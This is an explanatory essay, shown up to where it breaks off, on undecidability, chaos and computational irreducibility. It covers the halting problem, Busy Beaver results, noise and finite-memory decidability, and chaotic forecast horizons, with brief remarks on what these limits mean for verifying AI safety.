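# Undecidability, chaos and computational irreducibility: what each implies for predicting and verifying AI

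## What does it take to predict a system?

Undecidability, chaos and computational irreducibility each limit what anyone can work out in advance about a system that runs on fixed rules. Undecidability comes from the mathematical logic of the 1930s, chaos from the physics of motion and weather, and computational irreducibility from the physicist Stephen Wolfram's study of very simple programs in the 1980s. Each limit holds under its own conditions, and may rule out one kind of forecast while leaving another easy. Writers on artificial intelligence nonetheless often cite all three together as a reason why nobody can predict what an advanced AI system will do, or prove that it is safe.

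### States, rules and programs

The *state* of a system is a full description of it at one moment. The *update rule* turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use a pond of fast-breeding fish as their example. The state is a single number r between 0 and 1, the density of fish as a share of the highest density the pond could support, and a simple candidate for the rule is:

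r next week = 4 × r × (1 − r)

If a pond is at 0.3 this week, it will be at 0.84 next week, 0.5376 the week after and about 0.994 the week after that. The starting value is the *initial condition*, and a single predicted value for one later date is a *point prediction*.

The same starting density always leads to the same later densities, so the pond is a *deterministic* system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the whole world is deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. The French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea its best-known form in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature and could analyse them all, and for which nothing would be uncertain. But a rule can fix the future without anyone being able to predict it. Many readers have since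 mistakenly treated "deterministic" and "predictable" as one idea, and the philosopher Karl Popper even defined determinism by predictability. Laplace himself kept them separate. Two pages after describing the intellect, in a passage that *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) quotes, he explained why people need probability. He wrote that the path of an air molecule is as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference is our ignorance.

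Computer programs are also deterministic systems, at least when they receive no random input. An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions that a person or machine can carry out step by step without using judgement. A *program* is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run, and its *input* is the data it starts from. A *Turing machine*, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines each move from the symbol it is reading and its internal state. Most computer scientists accept that for every algorithm, some Turing machine can compute the same thing, so they treat a proof that no Turing machine can do a task as a proof that no algorithm can.

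The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. You can tell that its millionth symbol is a 1 without running it, because every even-numbered symbol is a 1. This is a *shortcut*, a way to find a later state without working through the steps in between.

### Prediction and verification

Prediction concerns what a system will do from a particular start. *Verification* means establishing, by proof or by an exhaustive check, that a system has a stated property in every case covered. Suppose the pond's keeper wants to be sure that the density never goes above 1 or below 0. If this week's density r is between 0 and 1, next week's density, 4r(1 − r), cannot be negative. It cannot exceed 1 either, because 1 − 4r(1 − r) equals (1 − 2r)², and a square is never below zero. So any density that starts between 0 and 1 stays there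 every week. This short proof does not tell the keeper what the density will be in week 60.

Running a program on one input also shows what it does on that input without verifying how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Because prediction and verification are different tasks, an argument that people cannot predict an AI system's exact outputs does not by itself show that they cannot verify anything about it. That conclusion needs a further argument, and much of the dispute is over whether anyone has given one.

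### The four parts of a prediction task

Whether someone can predict a system depends on what they are trying to predict, what information they start with, what resources they have and what counts as success. Changing any of these can make a hopeless task easy.

What it takes to predict a system depends partly on the question. A keeper might ask for the exact density in week 60, whether the density will ever fall below one in a thousand, or what it will average over ten years. Under the simple rule above, the long-run average settles at one half from almost every starting density, so the keeper can know it without knowing the density in any single week.

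Predicting a system requires both its starting state and its rule. Frigg and colleagues imagine three forecasters who differ in how much of this they know. The Demon, based on Laplace's imagined intellect, has unlimited computing power, the true rule and the true starting state. Its Senior Apprentice lacks only the exact starting state, so she calculates forward from a range of possible states, weighted by probability. The Freshman, a second apprentice, also has a slightly wrong rule. His rule is the pond formula given above, which differs from the true one in their story by at most 0.005 in any week. The researchers ran 1,024 starting points, all consistent with the same rough measurement, through both rules. After four weeks the two forecasts still overlapped fairly well, but after eight they had almost nothing in common, and the Freshman's gave a very low probability to what actually happened.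 These figures come from a single starting measurement in a toy model, though Frigg and colleagues add a general mathematical argument. They conclude that a forecaster can handle an imprecise starting state by giving probabilities, but has no comparable way to handle a rule that is nearly right.

Much of the theory of computation assumes that a system can be described completely. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), for instance, covers only systems whose starting state and behaviour have complete and finite descriptions.

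The resources needed to predict a system are mostly time and memory. The theory of Turing machines allows unlimited amounts of both, so some functions that count as computable might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Complexity theory measures how much of each a computation needs. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of checking whether a string of letters is a palindrome. The number of steps grows with the square of the string's length on a Turing machine with one tape, but only in proportion to the length on a machine with two. They also point out that the idea of a fastest method makes sense only for an infinite family of cases, because for any single case the fastest program is the one that simply prints the answer.

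A successful prediction can be an exact answer, an approximate one or a set of accurate probabilities. Weather forecasters often call a forecast useful while its anomaly correlation stays above 0.6. This score measures how well the predicted departures from normal match the observed ones. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports one set of experimental forecasts that met this standard for 27.5 days. They met a looser standard, beating a control by a statistically detectable margin, for 33 days.

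### Where each limit falls

| Limit | Part of the task it concerns | What it rules out | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | The question, when it ranges over infinitely many cases with no time limit | One algorithm that answers correctly in every case | No tool can tell, for every program anyone might write, whether it will finish or hang for ever |
| Chaos | The starting state, when the predictor has only a measurement of it | Detailed long-range forecasts, because tiny errors grow exponentially | The weather in one town on a given afternoon two months from now |
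| Computational irreducibility | The resources, compared with the system's own running time | A general method that reaches step n substantially faster than running the n steps | Many websites scramble a password thousands of times over before storing it, and nobody knows a way to skip to the end |
| Intractability | The resources, compared with what anyone could pay | An affordable answer, although a method for finding it exists | Perfect play in chess, a finite game with far too many positions to search |

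Chaos and undecidability are the easiest to confuse because both can make a fully deterministic system unpredictable. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) quotes the physicist Charles Bennett on the difference. In a chaotic system, uncertainty about the starting state grows over time, while in an undecidable one, essential facts about long-run behavior can't be determined even if the starting state is known exactly. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes a theoretical pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990, as a graduate student, which can imitate any Turing machine. The infinite decimal digits of the ball's starting position encode the data, and the bumpers perform the computation. Predicting whether the ball ever comes out means determining whether a program ever halts,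 and Turing proved that no general procedure can do that. The design requires placing the ball with infinite precision, which is impossible in a real machine.

Irreducibility and intractability both concern how much computation a prediction takes, but irreducibility compares it with running the system itself, while intractability compares it with the computing power available. A program with no shortcut may still be easy to run, since a laptop can get through a million simple steps in a moment. The lack of a shortcut matters only when someone needs the result before the system itself produces it, or needs it for more steps than anyone can run. An intractable problem takes too much computation to solve on any computer, however fast. Wolfram conjectures that most systems have no shortcut, which is a claim about typical systems and doesn't prove that any given system lacks one.

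A system can also be unpredictable for two reasons that are not limits of computation. First, an agent cleverer than its observer may choose moves that the observer would not have found, even when the observer can foresee who will win. Some writers call this Vingean uncertainty. Second, the evidence about a system may fit several hypotheses with different predictions about what it will do next.

### Different limits, different remedies

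*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) draws too strong a conclusion from combining two limits. The first is the incompleteness of formal reasoning, meaning that any consistent system of proof that covers arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The second is the growth of errors in chaotic systems. Ganguly calls these limits independent and argues from them that no reasoning agent can compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictions will hold. The claimed impossibility applies only when one method has to work for every environment, and even there the proof sketch asserts a link to the halting problem without constructing it. For one known system, Ganguly's own formula estimates the horizon from the size of the starting error, the rate at which errors grow and the error that the user will tolerate. Yet he concludes that long chains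 of reasoning and self-checking "inevitably degrade" in highly capable systems. Neither limit establishes that about any particular system, and Ganguly describes his application to language models as illustrative rather than empirical.

Undecidability, chaos and computational irreducibility call for different responses. When a question is undecidable, narrowing it can help, but better measurements or faster computers cannot. For example, Quanta Magazine reports a proof that no general method can tell whether any given material has a spectral gap, meaning that it takes some minimum energy to raise the material out of its lowest state. Physicists can still calculate the gap for many specific materials. Similarly, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case of an AI system complying with a policy, once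 the cases are complex enough. This leaves open the option of giving each case its own certificate of correctness for a checker to confirm.

Measuring a chaotic system's starting state more accurately makes it predictable for longer, but the gain can be small. Vonich and Hakim cite an earlier estimate that cutting the starting error of today's operational weather forecasts to a tenth would extend skill in the middle latitudes only to about 15 days. In their own experiment, they used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 to fit the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. But they needed the later weather to find those starting conditions, and it is not known whether anyone could find them in real time. When they fed the same conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement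 peaked at 21%, so much of the gain probably came from offsetting GraphCast's own errors.

A faster computer helps predict a computationally irreducible system because it can run the same steps and finish before the system does. It helps little when the number of steps doubles with each added element, since a computer twice as fast can handle only one more element in the same time.

The last remedy is to predict less detail. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that AI weather models owe much of their accuracy to this, because their training data leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, against 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. But the one-hour version also takes many more steps, each of which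 adds error, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. A cleaner test used a simplified model of the atmosphere with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. Networks of identical design forecast the large scales about seven times worse when trained on every scale at the finest time step than when trained on only the large scales at a coarse time step.

However, the neural networks that forecast weather well do not show the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances seen in physics-based models. If GraphCast also lacks this growth, its skillful month-long forecasts are weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable a month ahead.

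## Which questions about a program are undecidable, and do they stay so in a real machine?

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. His version was about machines that print digits forever, and later authors restated it in terms of halting.

### Turing's argument

The proof supposes that someone has solved the problem and derives a contradiction.

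1. Suppose a program called Checker exists. It takes the text of any program, together with an input for that program, and after finitely many steps it prints "halts" or "runs forever". It is always right.
2. A program's text is data, so a program can take its own text as input. Build a new program, Contrary, that contains Checker as a part. Given the text of some program P, Contrary first runs Checker to find out whether P halts when P's input is its own text.
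3. If Checker prints "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Checker prints "halts", Contrary loops forever. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Prokopenko and colleagues quote Charles Bennett's one-sentence argument that halting is undecidable. If a machine could work out in advance whether it will halt, someone could set it up to halt exactly when it predicted that it would run forever. They trace the contradiction to three ingredients: programs can take programs as data, the machine has unlimited storage, and it can turn an answer into its opposite. Of these, real machines lack only unlimited storage.

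The argument works against every proposed checker because the program that the checker fails on is built mainly from the checker itself. The checker can fail by giving a wrong answer, but it can also give no answer or print "unknown", as practical tools for analysing software do.

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s. *Rice's theorem* states that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable when asked of all programs. What a program computes is the relation between its inputs and outputs, so the theorem covers "does this program return 0 for every input?" but not questions about the program's text, such as its length, or about its running time on one input. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. "Asked of all programs" means that a single method must handle every program anyone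 could write in a general-purpose language, with no limit on memory. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that handles only programs of a restricted form, or one that may leave some cases unanswered. The same conditions apply to any argument that uses the halting problem to show that nobody can contain an advanced AI.

### Families, single cases and time limits

An undecidable question always covers infinitely many cases. For one fixed program with one fixed input, the answer is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that only prints "yes" or one that only prints "no" is correct. We may not know which one, but undecidability does not imply that we can never find out.

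Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine with only 25 states that tests the even numbers one after another and halts if it finds an exception. Whether this machine halts has a definite answer. Mathematicians have looked for it for more than 280 years, so the question is hard, but it is not undecidable.

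The same holds for any finite list of cases, since a table of the right answers would settle all of them. But a single program can also produce infinitely many cases if its inputs can be any length. A universal system is one program that can carry out any computation given the right input, and no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether it will halt.

A time limit also makes the question decidable. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps. The question can also be decided for all inputs at once. A Turing machine that reads one square per step can read at most t squares in t steps, so its behaviour up to step t depends on at most the first t symbols of its input. With two symbols there are at most 2^t such beginnings, and a tester can try them all. This works in principle for every t, but it is hopeless in practice for t much above 60 unless the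 tester finds a way to treat many inputs together.

Anyone who runs a program for long enough will see it halt if it ever does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will, because a program that has run for a trillion steps might stop at the next one. Computer scientists therefore call the question of whether a program halts *semi-decidable*. The same is true of whether a system will ever do some forbidden thing, since a long enough run will expose a violation if there is one, but only a proof can show that none will ever come.

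### The Busy Beaver problem

Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver problem in 1962 as a simple example of something that no algorithm can compute. It divides the halting problem into finite pieces, each of which has an answer.

A Turing machine with two symbols, 0 and 1, and n internal states can be written as a table with a row for each state. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*, one entry makes the machine replace a 0 with a 1, move one square to the right and go to row C. If every such machine starts on a tape filled with zeros, some halt and the others run forever. *S(n)* is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

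An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. You could run an n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it was still running after that, you would know that it never halts. Since the halting problem for blank tapes is also undecidable, no such algorithm exists. Yet each value of S(n) is a fixed number, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

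A 1983 competition in Dortmund produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870. The computer scientist Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that halts. An online collaboration, mostly of people with no academic post, completed the proof in 2024.

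The collaboration had to determine whether each five-state machine halts. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, but most differ only in the names of the internal states or in entries that the machine never reaches. Removing the duplicates left 181,385,789 machines. The collaboration wrote *deciders*, programs that return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown", and ran them in turn on each machine until one returned a definite result.

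| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine briefly, and detecting simple loops | 175,373,810 |
| Enclosing its behaviour in a set described by short blocks of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Other enclosing sets, some found by long searches | 6,617 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reducing it to a machine that already had a proof | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

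About 133 million of these machines never halt, so waiting could not settle whether they do. The enclosing-set methods prove that a machine never halts by finding a collection of configurations that includes the blank starting tape, contains no halting configuration, and has no step of the machine leading out of it. Being in the collection is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The pond-keeper's proof that the fish density stays between 0 and 1 uses an invariant too. The collection can be much larger than the set of configurations the machine actually visits, and in practice a looser description is often easier to check.

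One of the 13 machines that needed individual proofs, Skelet #1, has a table of only five rows. It runs without any simple pattern for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, then repeats a cycle of 8,468,569,863 steps forever while drifting along the tape. A simulation that goes one step at a time could not have got that far, so Shawn Ligocki and Pavel Kropitz found the cycle with a simulator that jumps over long stretches at once. Maja Kądziołka then proved it formally.

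The whole argument is written in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only the 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. According to the community's monthly bulletin, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished a second version in another proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026. Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate most of it.

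So people can completely settle a large piece of an undecidable family. The first two methods in the table dealt with all but 6,837 machines, or more than 99.99% of them. But these are tiny programs, and we can't infer from that share how much ordinary software a tool could settle. The proof also gives no method for machines with six states. Each new size may need new ideas, and Turing's result implies that no fixed set of deciders is enough for all sizes.

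### Why six states are still open

Blanchard and colleagues count about 33 billion six-state machines after removing duplicates. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 608 of them were still unsolved on 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if machines that are equivalent for this purpose are counted separately. The August 2026 bulletin reports 65 machines solved that month, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's faster progress to the increasing use of AI solvers.

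Some of the remaining machines are open because they encode a hard question about numbers. The best known is Antihydra, which a contributor identified in June 2024. It simulates a calculation that starts with 8 and, at each step, replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

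If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often in the sequence, this six-state machine will never halt. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance that it halts at less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million. But the sequence is not random, and nobody has proved that the machine runs forever. Its rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when a proof shows it never does. For another open six-state machine, the estimated chance of halting is 2/5.

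A second obstacle is that a machine may halt only after too many steps to simulate directly. The community has proved that S(6) is too large to write out in decimal digits. The proven bound uses a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, containing 65,536 twos. S(6) is larger than a second tower whose number of twos equals the value of the first. Contributors find such machines by proving rules about how the tape grows and then applying those rules instead of simulating every step.

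Even running times this large are not arbitrary numbers. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* explains that "run this program and count its steps" completely describes the running time, so a short program can't have a running time that is both huge and patternless. This description doesn't help a forecaster who can use it only by running the program.

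Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about Brady's failed forecast, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

### Machines that escape the axioms

For large enough machines, the obstacle is the axioms mathematicians use as well as a lack of ideas. Most mathematics rests on a standard list of axioms called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A Turing machine can be built to check every possible ZF proof, one by one, and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because such a proof would also prove ZF's consistency.

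ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(n) either, where n is the number of states in that machine. If it could, it could also prove that the machine is still running after S(n) steps, and therefore that the machine never halts.

The size of the smallest such machine is unknown. Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gave the first explicit one, with 7,910 states. The record had fallen to 432 by August 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, it then fell to 215 in under two weeks in October 2026, and AI models helped with several of the steps. Vladimir Reshetnikov set the current record on 21 October. The wiki links to a computer-checked proof file for it but lists no refereed paper.

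The threshold for ZF therefore lies between 6 and 215 states, since ZF can reproduce the five-state proof. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), Aaronson conjectured that it is at most 20. After the record for S(6) jumped in 2025, he wrote in the comments on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his guess.

Logicians call a statement like "this 215-state machine never halts" undecidable in ZF, but here the word describes one statement relative to one list of axioms, unlike in Turing's theorem. The machine still either halts or doesn't, and a stronger list of axioms can prove that it doesn't. Stronger lists also leave some machines unsettled. For one that adds an axiom about extremely large infinite sets, the smallest machine on the wiki's list has 493 states. These machines were designed to encode a question about consistency. They show that the axioms can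 fail to settle whether a small program halts, but they are little evidence of how often this happens with programs written for other purposes.

### Simple motion that nobody can decide

Cristopher Moore, who designed the theoretical pinball machine that can imitate any Turing machine, published a more general construction in 1990 and 1991. His *generalized shifts* are simple dynamical systems whose long-run behaviour is undecidable even when the starting state is known exactly.

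An endless row of binary digits with a point in it, such as …0110.1001…, where every digit not shown is 0, can represent a position in a square. The digits to the right of the point form a binary fraction x, and the digits to the left, read outwards from the point, form another fraction y. In the example, x is 0.5625 and y is 0.375. The ordinary shift moves the point one place to the right at each step. This doubles x and removes its whole part, which becomes the first digit of y, so x is now 0.125 and y is 0.6875. The shift stretches the square in one direction, squeezes it in the other, and cuts and restacks the result.

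At each step, a generalized shift reads a fixed number of digits around the point, replaces them with other digits, and moves the point left or right. The replacement and the move depend only on the digits it read.

That is enough to imitate any Turing machine. The digits next to the point hold the machine's internal state and the symbol it is reading, the other digits hold the rest of the tape, and the tape moves while the head stays still. Each pattern of digits near the point corresponds to a rectangle in the square, and the rule stretches, squeezes and moves each rectangle by its own fixed formula. The system is a short list of such formulas, but asking whether the position ever enters a particular region amounts to asking whether the Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can answer for every starting position. Moore wrote of such systems, in a passage that Prokopenko and colleagues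 quote, that "virtually any question about their long-term dynamics is undecidable".

A tape with finitely many 1s corresponds to an ordinary fraction, such as 9/16, that we can write exactly. Applying the formulas gives the exact position after any stated number of steps. Only the questions without a time limit are undecidable.

The construction stores its memory in the digits of a position. A tape with 1,000 used cells on one side of the head needs 1,000 binary digits of x, so the system must respond to differences in position of about 10^-301 of the side of the square. The width of a proton is about 10^-42 of the width of the observable universe, so no physical object can store a tape that way. Other universal systems, such as the cellular automaton rule 110, avoid the need for this precision by spreading their memory over a row of cells, but the row must be unlimited.

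In a *hybrid system*, a digital controller acts on something that changes continuously, as a thermostat does with a room. Engineers want to know whether such a system can ever reach an unsafe condition. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) describes a large literature that tries to find the exact border between the decidable and undecidable versions of this question. It is undecidable in general but decidable for *timed automata*, which are finite controllers with clocks, and several working verification tools rely on that model. For some very simple systems, nobody knows whether the question is decidable. One such system has a single variable and a rule made of a few straight-line pieces, which is Moore's construction with one dimension fewer.

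In a hybrid system, a limit on time does not always limit the number of steps. Some hybrid systems can switch infinitely many times in a finite time, like an idealised ball whose bounces get ever shorter until it comes to rest. Checking whether an event happens within ten seconds in such a system may involve infinitely many steps, and a simulation of those ten seconds may never finish.

### Finite memory makes the question decidable

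Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory in total, including its disk and processor registers, can be in at most 2^m different states. If it receives no outside input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next, so once a state recurs, the computer repeats the same cycle forever. It must therefore halt or start repeating within 2^m steps.

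This gives an algorithm for the halting problem on such machines. The algorithm simulates the computer and answers "runs forever" if the computer is still running after 2^m steps. The limit 2^m serves the same purpose as S(n) does for Turing machines, but unlike S(n), it can be computed. The results about undecidable futures do not carry over to these machines. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, for example, explicitly assumes that any system that does not cycle has infinitely many possible states.

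Turing's contradiction doesn't reappear, because the checker is too big. It must store a copy of the simulated computer, which takes m bits, and a counter, which takes about another m. A Contrary program containing this checker needs more than m bits, so it is not one of the machines the checker has to check.

However, the number of states is enormous even for small devices.

| Memory | Number of possible states |
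|---|---|
| 300 bits | about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe |
| 1 kilobyte (8,192 bits) | about 10^2,466 |
| 16 gigabytes (about 137 billion bits) | a number with about 41 billion digits |

No one can run a simulation for that many steps. So the question is decidable but intractable.

In complexity theory, *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the algorithm takes. The simulation above needs only about 2m bits, so the halting question for machines with m bits of memory belongs to this class. It is also *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that an efficient method for answering it would give an efficient method for every question in PSPACE. Almost all researchers think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so this limit is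 less firmly established than Turing's, which is a theorem.

Real computers also take input from users, sensors and networks. Their runs need not repeat, since new input can push them out of a cycle. But the set of possible states is still finite, so whether any sequence of inputs could lead to a forbidden state remains decidable and PSPACE-complete. The figure m has to include all the memory and storage the program can use, including any storage it can rent over the internet.

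PSPACE-completeness describes the hardest cases in a family, so a particular program may be easier to analyze. A program that counts from 0 to 2^64 and then stops would run for about 585 years at a billion steps per second, but anyone who reads it can see that it halts. How hard a program is to analyze depends on whether it has a structure that someone can find, as most of the five-state Busy Beaver machines did.

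### What noise changes

Physical systems also have noise, small disturbances that the rule doesn't describe. Moore's construction depends on unlimited precision, and any noise would wipe out the distant digits, so undecidability might disappear from realistic models. Several groups have proved versions of this under different assumptions about the noise.

In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001), Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani modeled noise as worst-case changes to a system. In their noisy Turing machine, noise can alter any tape symbol farther than some distance d from the head, so a larger d means weaker noise. For any fixed d, it is decidable whether the noisy machine could reach a given condition. Symbols beyond that distance can be anything, so only the tape within d of the head matters, and it has finitely many possible contents.

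They call a system *robust* if arbitrarily weak noise makes nothing reachable that was unreachable without noise. For a robust system, "does it ever reach this condition?" is decidable, and the method runs two searches side by side:

- The first search runs the exact system and answers "yes" if the condition occurs.
- The second tries d = 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and answers "no" as soon as it finds a noise level at which even the opponent cannot bring the condition about.

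If the condition occurs, the first search ends. If it doesn't occur and the system is robust, some level of noise is too weak to cause it, and the second search ends. If the system is not robust, both searches may run forever, but neither gives a wrong answer.

So the result depends on robustness, and no algorithm can tell for every system whether it is robust. Asarin and Bouajjani showed that it is still undecidable in general whether something could happen under arbitrarily weak noise. A search can confirm any "no", but no search can confirm every "yes", which is the reverse of the case without noise. They proved the same for three types of system with continuous variables, including simple hybrid systems.

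Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Emmanuel Hainry extended this to a much wider range of systems in *Computation with Perturbed Dynamical Systems* (2013). They assume that the system stays in a bounded region, and that its rule is computable and can magnify small differences only by a limited factor in each step. They also proved the converse, that for every decidable question there is a robust system that answers it. Later work by Manon Blanc and Bournez relates the noise a system tolerates to the memory needed to predict it. If a system tolerates disturbances to every digit after the first *n*, and *n* grows only polynomially with the length of the input, then the question is in PSPACE, meaning that it can be answered with an amount of memory that also grows polynomially.

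Random noise can make a system's long-run statistics easier to compute, even though it makes the next few steps harder to predict. Suppose that every step adds a small random error, which could in principle carry the system anywhere in its region. The system will then almost certainly visit every part of the region eventually, so it is more useful to ask how much of its time it spends in each part. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, showed that for some simple systems without noise, no algorithm can compute these long-run shares. With random noise added, they become computable. If the noise also has a smooth distribution, they can be computed efficiently, with effort that grows only polynomially with the number of correct digits wanted.

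Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2015) showed in *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* that, for a system with few variables, the memory the calculation takes grows polynomially with the number of digits that survive the noise. If the error in Moore's square were a millionth of its side, only about 20 binary digits of x and 20 of y would survive from one step to the next. The system would then compute like a machine with about 40 bits of memory.

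These theorems assume a bounded region, and the efficient versions also assume a small, fixed number of variables. An ordinary computer has billions of memory cells, each a separate variable, and its circuits restore every cell to a clean 0 or 1 before errors can build up. Noise in each part therefore does little to reduce the memory of the whole. In 2001, Peter Gács constructed an endless row of simple cells that can carry out any computation reliably even though every cell occasionally misfires, as long as misfires are rare enough. Noise alone doesn't remove undecidability in a system like that. The firmer reason the halting question is decidable for a digital computer is that its memory is finite, although the number of possible states means that answering it takes a lot of computation.

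## What does chaos make unpredictable, and what does it leave predictable?

Unlike the undecidability of Moore's systems, chaos is a problem for forecasters because they can only measure the starting state.

A deterministic system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially while its motion stays within bounds. The bounds matter because a growing error eventually becomes as large as the whole range of possible states. By contrast, if a savings account doubles every ten years, any error in the opening balance doubles too, but it stays the same share of the total, so the balance is easy to predict.

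### The forecast horizon

The path that a system follows through its possible states is its *trajectory*. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If two trajectories start a small distance δ apart, then after a time t they are about δ × e^(λt) apart, for as long as that distance stays small. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of size Δ can therefore find out how long the forecast will last:

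Δ = δ × e^(λt), which gives t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

This time t is the *forecast horizon*. It depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so each tenfold reduction in that error adds the same amount of time.

In the fish pond, where next week's density is 4r(1 − r), one step multiplies a small difference in r by the slope of the curve at that point, which is 4 − 8r. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of that slope's absolute value. It equals ln 2, or about 0.69, for almost every starting density, so a small error doubles each week on average. Suppose the true density is 0.301 and the keeper measures 0.300. After eight weeks the true density is 0.719 and the keeper's forecast is 0.448. The error has grown from 0.001 to 0.271, close to the 0.256 that eight doublings would give. It shrank between the second and third weeks, because the density was near one half,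 where the curve is almost flat.

An error of 10^-10 grows to span the pond's full range in about 33 weeks, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Measuring the density to 20 decimal places instead of 10 would extend the forecast only to about 66 weeks.

### A chaotic system with a shortcut

The pond's rule has a formula that skips all the weeks in between. Choose an angle θ so that the starting density equals sin²θ. Next week's density is then

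4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sinθ cosθ)² = sin²(2θ)

Each week doubles the angle, so the density after n weeks is sin²(2ⁿθ).

Even with the formula, a keeper who has only a measurement cannot predict the density far ahead. The starting angle can be written in binary as a fraction of a half-turn. Doubling the fraction shifts its digits, as in Moore's square, and digits that pass the point no longer matter because sin² repeats every half-turn. The density in week n therefore depends only on the starting digits after the nth. A keeper who knows the first 33 binary digits, or about ten decimal digits, knows nothing about the density in week 33.

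If the starting angle is known exactly, the forecast takes little computing. Suppose the angle is 1/1,000,003 of a half-turn. The angle in week n then depends only on the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 1,000,003, which a computer can find by repeated squaring. For the trillionth week this takes about 40 squarings. Forecasting a chaotic system far ahead always takes a great deal of information about its starting state, but it can take very little computing, as it does for the pond.

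### Lorenz's model of convection

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave chaos its best-known example. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), he studied a layer of fluid heated from below, simplified to three numbers. X measures how strongly the fluid is circulating, Y the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z how far the temperature departs from an even change with height. They change at these rates:

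- X changes at the rate 10(Y − X)
- Y changes at the rate 28X − Y − XZ
- Z changes at the rate XY − (8/3)Z

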